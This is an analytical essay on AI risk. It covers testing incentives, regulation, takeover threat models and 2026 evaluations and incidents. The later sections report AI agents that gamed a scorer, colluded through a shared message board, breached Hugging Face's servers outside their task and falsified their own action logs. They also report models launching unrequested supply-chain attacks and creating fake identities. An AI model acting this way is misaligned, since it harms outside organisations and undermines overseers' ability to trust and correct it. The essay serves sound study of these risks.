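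By November the dispute was about a later generation of models. Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. According to ETV Bharat, the analysis Sam McCandlish promised will also cover where the company stands relative to that policy and what new safety measures it is taking. A threshold slows research only if someone decides that a model has crossed it, and a company can train another model before that is settled.

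### Why a company might skip tests

A simple model shows how competition can lead companies to test less than they would like. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $10 billion, and careful tests delay a new model by a month. If both test, or neither does, they share the market equally. If only one tests, it gets $2 billion and its faster rival gets $8 billion. Skipping the tests also exposes a company to accidents that cost it an average of $1 billion. Each company's expected profits are then:

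| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Company skips tests | $7 billion | $4 billion |

In an invented example with two competing AI companies, each earns $2 billion more by skipping safety tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn $4 billion each, although they would earn $5 billion each if both tested. These figures leave out harm to everyone else, which makes the result worse for the public than for the companies.

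Three changes could alter this outcome. First, accidents could become more expensive for the company that causes them. If their expected cost rises above $3 billion, a company does better to test even if its rival doesn't. OpenAI's experience suggests that the cost can be considerable. Since the July attack, it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its two pauses also took up weeks of training time, which suggests that a company that tests too little can end up slower than one that tests properly from the start.

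Faster testing would also help. Suppose companies share their tests and tools, which shortens the delay, so that a company that skips testing while its rival tests wins only $5.5 billion of the market instead of $8 billion. After subtracting the cost of accidents, a company would then earn more by testing than by skipping, whether its rival tests ($5 billion compared with $4.5 billion) or skips ($4.5 billion compared with $4 billion). OpenAI is working with other companies on a common way to rate the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards, though it hasn't shown that this will make testing faster.

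The other possibility is a legal requirement to test. In the original example, an expected fine of more than $2 billion would make testing worthwhile. If the fine is $5 billion, the authorities have to catch more than 40 per cent of the companies that break the rule. If they catch only 10 per cent, the expected fine is $0.5 billion and skipping the tests is still more profitable. Inspectors therefore need access to the company, particularly if it has to test models that it never releases to the public.

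A testing rule in one country may not be enough, since companies elsewhere could continue without the delay. The rule also has to require tests before companies use a model for research, not just before they release it. Otherwise, they can comply and still race to build the next one.

### Proposals and laws

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI development should move only as fast as confidence in its safety allows. Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki favours combining continued development with coordinated slowdowns. He thinks companies' voluntary policies may eventually have to become widely mandated standards, perhaps involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the pace of development, partly because models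 are getting better at manipulating their own written reasoning.

This is close to Turchin's claim that testing holds back self-improvement, but Pachocki's principle is a recommendation that companies can choose not to follow. It also doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, so two companies with identical test results could reach different decisions, and the one with more to lose from a delay might find the results more reassuring.

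On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it. METR's assessment led some critics to call Anthropic's position contradictory. But given the incentives described above, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do so alone.

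Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. They could see whether a company tests its unreleased models. But they would have little effect on the pace of development unless they could also delay a training run, or publish their findings in time for someone else to delay it.

One way to decide when work may continue is to require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case, a method from safety-critical industries, as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. If a company needed a convincing safety case before each large training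 run, the time spent producing it would become part of the generation time, but if it needed one only before release, research could continue while the case was being prepared.

OpenAI's September incident shows both the use and the weakness of this method. The company's safety case for the training run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent proved the first assumption wrong. Because OpenAI had stated the assumption, it knew which part of its argument had failed and what it had to repair before it resumed training. But a reviewer who only read the argument might have accepted it without discovering that the assumption was false.

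Legal duties are still developing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides for outside auditors but is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, 2026).

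OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act, which already apply to the largest developers. The framework's process for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Most of the process therefore does little to slow research with internal models.

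## How far above human ability must a dangerous AI be?

The fact that laws cover only released models would matter less if an AI had to be vastly superior to people before it could cause a catastrophe. Developers would go through many generations of fairly harmless models, with time to notice and correct problems. But if a moderately superhuman AI is dangerous, the first dangerous model could be one that a company has neither released nor fully tested.

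### The case for vast superiority

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. How capable an AI must be to gain this advantage depends on its opponents. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

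Bostrom expects an AI to gain this advantage mainly because he thinks a fast takeoff is likely. In a fast takeoff, an AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it in days or even hours. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a December 2018 essay, his argument depends on this speed because it leaves governments and other institutions no time to hold the AI back.

Speed also determines how far the leading project gets ahead of the next one. Suppose two projects make the same progress, but one started six months earlier. If capability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of:

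2^(6/d)

A six-month lead makes an AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, 64 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times as capable (26 doublings) if it doubles every week. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, one-month tests held the pace to about one doubling a month. A heavy verification burden can therefore stop one AI from becoming millions of times as capable as the others, provided its developer runs the tests. If only a decisive advantage were dangerous, this would remove much of the danger.

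### Decisive and major advantages

*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2018) argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world. For example, it might destroy humanity and be destroyed itself in the attack. Sotala therefore adds a lower threshold than world domination, which he calls a major strategic advantage. An AI has one if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines a catastrophic risk as one that could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

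Sotala describes several routes to these advantages:

| Route | What happens | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Someone finds an efficient way to run AI when powerful computers are already cheap, and runs thousands or millions of copies | Decisive |
| Speed explosion | AIs design faster computers, which let them design the next ones sooner | Decisive |
| Intelligence explosion | AIs design more intelligent AIs | Decisive |
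| Collective takeoff | Many AIs trade with one another and outgrow the human economy | Decisive |
| Gradual shift in power | People hand over more and more decisions to AI | Either |
| Crucial capabilities | An AI gets good enough at biological warfare, hacking or manipulation to overcome existing defences | Major, possibly decisive |

An intelligence explosion is only one of the six, so slowing it would leave the others open. A collective takeoff could also be fairly slow. Sotala cites a scenario in which a population of AIs grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in ten years, doubling about every seven months.

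"Disjunctive" means any one route is enough. Suppose four routes each have a 10 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If the same events would open all four routes, it could be as low as 10 per cent. The routes probably do overlap. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala wrote that an AI that had gradually gained power could later find a way to make itself far more powerful. His list shows that the argument for danger doesn't depend on a single scenario, but he doesn't estimate how likely any route is, so the list doesn't show how great the danger is.

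His summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), includes two scenarios in which the AI is far from all-powerful. In one, many weak AIs could each be overtaken by a rival, so they attack early despite poor odds, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In the other, Google follows the advice of an AI strategist that officially only makes suggestions. The advice makes the company so powerful that nobody can stop it, and code written by the AI secretly sabotages rival projects.

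### Human ability in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he calculates how many copies of the first human-level AI its developer could run. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer with enough computers to train one could also run a great many copies:

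copies = computing used for training / (computing per copy per second × seconds)

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and, by Karnofsky's comparison, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. If each copy works around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, and a full-time employee works 2,000, the copies do the work of about 1.4 billion people.

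These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Karnofsky based them on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, but used a tenth of its central estimate of the computing needed to run a copy, and ten times its central estimate of the computing available for training in 2036. With the central estimates for both, the developer could run only 3.2 million copies. Karnofsky points out that using all of the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his, though the AI would arrive later.

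The result depends on how much computation training takes compared with running. If a human-level AI took only 10²⁷ operations to train and still needed 10¹⁴ per second to run, the same calculation gives 317,000 copies. That is about the size of a large company's workforce, and governments have a lot of experience controlling large companies. The developer could run more copies by buying or renting more computers. Karnofsky expects the AIs to earn money to pay for these and to find ways to run more copies on the same machines.

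Adding more copies of an AI also helps more with some kinds of work than others. If each doubling of the copies adds a fixed amount to their progress on one hard scientific problem, going from one copy to 317 million adds that amount only about 28 times. But if each copy attacks a different computer system or talks to a different person, a million copies can do about a million times as much as one. Large numbers of human-level AIs might therefore be much more dangerous as hackers or manipulators than as inventors of new weapons.

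Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and work together, and leaves the reasons for later posts. He argues that people might be unable to switch off the AIs' computers, because the AIs could bribe, threaten or persuade humans to rent property and servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing ordinary work. From such a "headquarters" they could recruit more allies and develop weapons.

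Limiting the number of copies might not be enough either. If many people can rent powerful computers, one escaped AI with a few human allies could make money to run more copies of itself. These scenarios are speculative, as Karnofsky says, and each requires the AIs to avoid detection for a long time. The AIs would probably have to be better than most people at deception and computer security, even if they were no more intelligent overall.

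### Would thirty improvements add up to a billion?

Turchin's estimate of AI superiority is much higher. He counts about 30 ways for an AI to improve and assumes that each makes it twice as capable. If the gains multiply, the total gain is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. He calls a twofold gain very conservative, and his rough guesses for the separate gains multiply to about 10³³.

The total changes enormously if the gains overlap or are slightly smaller:

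| Independent improvements | Total if each gives a twofold gain | Total if each gives a 1.5-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 192,000 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 3,300 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 |

Many of the improvements on Turchin's list do seem to overlap. For example, he counts getting more computers and running more copies separately, but more copies need more computers. He also counts money, which helps mainly by paying for other items on the list. His evidence that the gains multiply comes from a chess experiment with more processors and faster ones, which are only two of the 30 improvements.

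The meaning of "a billion times" is also unclear. Turchin suggests that an intelligence ten times better would win a fixed game at odds of 10 to 1. He then treats a billionfold gain as equal to a billion people, without explaining how to convert odds of winning into numbers of people.

A moderately superhuman AI would require much less improvement. Turchin thinks an AI still confined by its developers could become 10 to 1,000 times more capable through learning and better rules for its own thinking. A thousandfold gain takes only ten independent doublings. He also notes that an AI needs only enough intelligence to win at a particular task, so diminishing returns beyond that point don't matter.

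### Three routes and their defences

The ability an AI needs depends on whether people misuse it, it acts against its operators, or people slowly give up control.

An AI only has to know more than its user to make misuse dangerous. A model as good as an ordinary specialist would add little for specialists but could help many other people. Suppose that 10,000 people know how to make a weapon that could kill millions, and one person in 10 million would want to make one. The expected number of people with both the knowledge and the wish is 0.001. If AI gave the knowledge to a billion people, that number would rise to 100. Far fewer would succeed, because most would fail at the practical work or get caught.

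Defences against misuse mostly target the person misusing the AI, and none of the following requires anyone to outwit a superhuman AI. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor accounts for suspicious use, though they can't monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Suppliers can check who orders dangerous materials, and police can investigate. Hospitals can stockpile medicines and keep offline copies of their records.

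Sotala argues that people can already do catastrophic harm without superhuman ability. The Soviet Union could produce about 90 to 100 tonnes of weaponised smallpox a year, and the nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia could probably kill most of humanity. He thinks the values of the people in charge have prevented such disasters so far. His examples of harm from hacking are less severe. The WannaCry program infected over 230,000 computers in more than 150 countries in 2017 and disrupted healthcare, but he knew of no cyberattack that had directly caused a death.

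An AI that acts against its operators needs more skills than one that helps a criminal. It has to hide its plans, get past security, obtain computers or human help, and keep going once people notice. Great skill at hacking might make up for a poor understanding of people, so it doesn't have to be superhuman at everything. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company in July 2026, though they were far from able to take over the world.

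Developers can restrict such an AI's access to the internet, monitor what it does and shut it down. Its dependence on people is another obstacle, because an AI that needs human workers to keep power stations running would harm itself by killing them. Sotala points out that pandemics are hard to target and that damage to the economy threatens the AI's own resources. An AI that wants to survive therefore has a reason to avoid indiscriminate attacks until robots can do the necessary work. But it could use threats to get more resources, and an AI that doesn't care whether it survives has no such reason for restraint.

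AI would need the least exceptional ability to cause a slow loss of control. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a catastrophe that begins with AI getting better at goals people can measure. Suppose a city uses AI to reduce reported crime. Reports might fall because the streets are safer or because crimes have become harder to report. If officials reward the drop either way, AI will get better at producing it, and people will gradually lose influence over what actually happens.

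Christiano also thinks training could produce AI systems that try to expand their own influence, much as successful companies or species spread. These systems could eventually dominate and cause sudden breakdowns, and by then people may be unable to take back control. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compares AIs to 100 billion employees who do almost all the work. People would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

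An AI only has to be cheaper or better than people at ordinary jobs to begin this process. People can resist by keeping staff who can do the work without AI, requiring human approval for important decisions, and checking results that the usual measures miss. But a company that takes these steps may lose business to one that doesn't.

Human approval may also offer little protection in practice. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and a manager can examine 50, the manager sees 0.5 per cent of them. Sotala cites automatic missile defences that give operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. The verification burden helps to cause this kind of disaster, because when checking takes too long, people approve decisions they haven't checked or stop requiring approval.

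### Intelligence and power

Sceptics about AI takeover point out that intelligence is not the same as power. For example, a president can order a nuclear attack, while a more intelligent person without that office can't. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power also comes from resources and institutions, that defenders will have AI too, and that action in the physical world takes time.

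Sotala uses the same example to argue that nobody needs superhuman intelligence to start a nuclear war. Both points are correct. The danger depends on whether an AI could obtain this kind of authority or influence someone who has it. It might persuade or blackmail an official, or simply be given the authority. Sotala suggests that a company might put an AI in charge to keep up with its competitors, or because it trusts the AI's values. People might also come to follow an AI adviser that has never been wrong, because ignoring it would put their jobs at risk.

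Physical limits are the best argument against a takeover within days. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that an AI would need new technology for a decisive advantage, and that developing it would require experiments that more thinking cannot speed up. The AI would also need factories, energy, raw materials and permits. The essay estimates that putting all this in place would take years or even decades.

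In the comments on the essay, one reader imagined an AI ordering proteins by post and using them to build tiny machines that double in number every 100 seconds and could produce a million nuclear missiles in about two hours. Two hours is 72 doublings, enough to turn a trillionth of a gram into thousands of tonnes. But bacteria that divide every 20 minutes could double 72 times in a day, and they run out of food long before that. Another reader's figures imply that extracting enough uranium from seawater would mean processing about half the water in the Mediterranean, which would be impossible in a few hours. The comment itself mistakenly says it would take more than the whole sea.

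The first reader accepted the objection about uranium and replied that the AI could threaten the world with engineered viruses instead. This would take much less infrastructure, but it is a different claim, because spreading a disease could kill millions without giving the AI control of anything. The physical limits are therefore a much better argument against a sudden decisive advantage than against a major one. They hardly apply to a slow loss of control, in which people build the factories and hand them over to the AI.

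*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), also by Sotala, discusses the view that small errors in forecasts of complex systems grow so quickly that extra intelligence soon stops improving the forecasts. If so, even an AI far more intelligent than humans could not plan a takeover in detail years ahead.

Sotala replies that people may be far from these limits. In a forecasting tournament, the best amateurs were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead. They also outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. An AI also doesn't need to foresee everything. A strong chess player can't work out a winning plan from the first move, but wins by responding better to each new position.

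Some sceptics argue instead from the lack of evidence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) said that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement or autonomous strategic awareness, and that talk of extinction distracted people from the growing power of a few companies. The evidence on self-improvement has changed since then, and METR attributes much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. El Louadi's concern about corporate power is harder to dismiss. It may even support Sotala's Google scenario, because an AI advising one of these companies would have access to more resources than it could gather by itself.

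The dispute over defence depends partly on whether the defenders' AIs are on their side. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or countries won't help if their AIs cooperate with one another against people. But if the AIs have different goals, or most are loyal to their users, an AI that attacks will face opponents about as capable as itself. In that case, a moderately superhuman AI could still do great damage, but it would find it much harder to take over.

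Even loyal AIs may not help in time. Suppose attackers and defenders both have an AI that can find a serious flaw in hospital software in a day. The defenders' AI might write the repair that same day, but if hospitals take six months to install it, attackers have six months to use the flaw. Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting access to their best hacking models at first, as OpenAI did with Astra. This prevents the attack only if the restriction lasts until the hospitals have installed the repair and no rival releases an equally capable model before then.

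## What have tests and incidents shown about danger so far?

Researchers can measure some of the abilities an AI would need to cause a catastrophe. By 2026, they had tested how well AI systems break into computer networks, help beginners with laboratory biology and change people's minds. That year, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers without permission.

### Breaking into computers

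The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. That later version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder concludes that the best models have outgrown AISI's tests.

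Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37 per cent of the time. But even one success shows that a model can complete the whole attack.

Small improvements at each step can make a large difference to an attack this long. Suppose a model has the same chance q of completing each step, and one failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is:

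q³²

A model that completes each step 96.3 per cent of the time would then succeed in 30 per cent of attacks. Raising that to 98.4 per cent would double its success rate to 60 per cent. If better defences cut the model's chance at each step to 90 per cent, it would complete only about 3 per cent of attacks. Real models can retry a failed step, so the true relationship is more complicated.

The simulated network was an easy target. According to daily.dev, AISI cautioned that its results apply to weakly defended systems and that the model's performance against well-defended ones is uncertain.

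OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can break into many well-defended systems without human help, or if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra is the first model to receive this rating. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

Outside tests support the view that Astra is a large advance, but also show its limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did better than Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, and found and exploited several unknown flaws that Sol had missed, some in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Astra can still meet OpenAI's definition, which refers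 to many well-defended systems, not all of them.

The rating describes what Astra could break into. The harm would depend on which systems an attacker chose and how quickly their owners could repair them.

### Attacks nobody asked for

AISI also tested whether Astra would attack targets without permission. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software to reach the people who rely on it. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking. The tests were simulated, so no real software was at risk.

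These figures count completed attacks, so they combine how often a model tries with how often it succeeds. If both models tried in 30 per cent of runs, Sol would have succeeded in about 21 per cent of its tries and Astra in about 97 per cent, which would make Astra more skilful. If both succeeded in half their tries, Sol would have tried in about 13 per cent of runs and Astra in about 58 per cent, which would make Astra much more willing to break the rules. The published percentages alone don't show which is closer to the truth.

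OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a report from the software security company Socket, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own programmers' work, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

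Both sets of results may be correct, because a model can respect limits in one setting and ignore them in another. Socket reports that Astra created fake identities in some of the outside tests. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its own results show, so Astra's score of zero could be falsely reassuring.

### Helping beginners in the laboratory

In biology, the main fear is that AI could help people without expert training make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment on this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions each in a real laboratory. They worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

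Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8 per cent.

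Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, though chance could explain even that gap. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of these, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

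The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of people without AI and 40 per cent of those with AI to complete the central tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The participants also had trouble getting good help from the models. The models often suggested the wrong materials for one task, and beginners may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do manual tasks. Two in five people in the AI group never sent the models a picture of their work.

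In another way, the trial was easier than making a real weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project. Someone working in secret would have to find the equipment and materials first.

Anthropic's assessments of its newer models are more worrying. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers new kinds of weapon, which could do far more damage than past disasters. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its models reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests, concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly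 uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The trial doesn't refute Anthropic's judgement, because the best models that participants used were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which they had only for the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. The trial is also weak evidence about CB-2, since trained biologists can ask better questions than beginners and recognise bad answers. But Anthropic's judgement isn't a measurement of what people can do in a laboratory. In the trial, models with excellent scores on biology benchmarks gave beginners little practical help, and the same could be true of newer models. Only a similar trial with those models would show whether it is.

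### Changing people's minds

The best evidence that AI has passed human experts is in persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

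The human opponents included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament with over 1,000 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, received pay for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. Each figure below is the rise in agreement compared with a chat about something unrelated:

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
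|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

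The AI's advantage came from writing faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's messages as short and slow as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

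In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat. AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

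These results are far from showing that an AI could talk an official into a disastrous decision. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, talking to strangers in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes or less. An official can refuse to reply, ask a colleague or call someone they trust. People may also do better face to face, which the experiments did not test.

The results are more worrying for people who check AI systems' work. Participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false, and false claims changed their minds about as much as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI with bad goals could persuade its auditors. Expert auditors might be harder to fool than the public, but AI still had a 5.4-point lead among participants who knew more about the topic, compared with 7.0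 points among those who knew less.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI agents causing harm outside a company is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running a test in which agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

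The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's scoring program worked. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without breaking into anything. But they believed the program would also check how they got the strings, so they looked for information that would help them get past that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never included one, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

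Of 533 agents that had already been using the message board for several hours, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. The reasoning of the agents that joined shows they knew it was unethical and outside their task. They took part because they thought the research would be useful to the whole group, and they were inclined to help their "peers".

Working together made the agents more capable. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. The group resembled Turchin's "virtual scientific institute" of AI copies and had the kinds of conflicts he expected. The agents sometimes duplicated one another's work or got in one another's way, and by 13 July they still had no general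 method of fooling the scorer.

The agents did real but limited damage. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that they reached five customer datasets, which seemed to be related to AI tests. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), but it had to rebuild some machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators.

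Hugging Face also used AI in its defence. AI first alerted the company to the intrusion, then analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of the usual days. But safeguards on the commercial models the company tried first blocked the analysis, because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use a model it could run on its own computers. Safeguards that block attackers can also slow down defenders, unless the developer makes an exception for defenders.

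OpenAI noticed the attack late, despite earlier warnings. In May, agents had first used the same software to leave one another messages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI discovered that someone had broken into the software, took it offline and repaired it. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI did not detect the new activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

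### What the investigation could establish

Checking what the agents had done was a large task. METR and Redwood Research had three investigators at OpenAI for a total of six days, with about 1,300 very long records to read. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per record, though some of it went to other experiments.

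At least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in falsifying some of it. The false entries that METR found were small trials, but METR could not rule out larger falsifications that were better hidden. An agent that can alter its own record can deceive any checker who relies on that record alone.

The investigation was also narrow. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at the period around the attack. They did not assess how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not run new experiments on the main model, the research prototype that OpenAI had withdrawn.

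The prototype ran without the safeguards OpenAI gives its public products. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later found that the instructions and software ChatGPT uses can reduce models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging, though heavy enough use could cancel out the gain. Safeguards on public products also don't protect anyone from a model that the company uses without them.

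People close to the incident drew different but compatible lessons from it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better test score, not to harm it, but a more capable group with the same priorities could do much more harm.

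### Other intrusions

Models from companies other than OpenAI have also attacked outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests before release. Three Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

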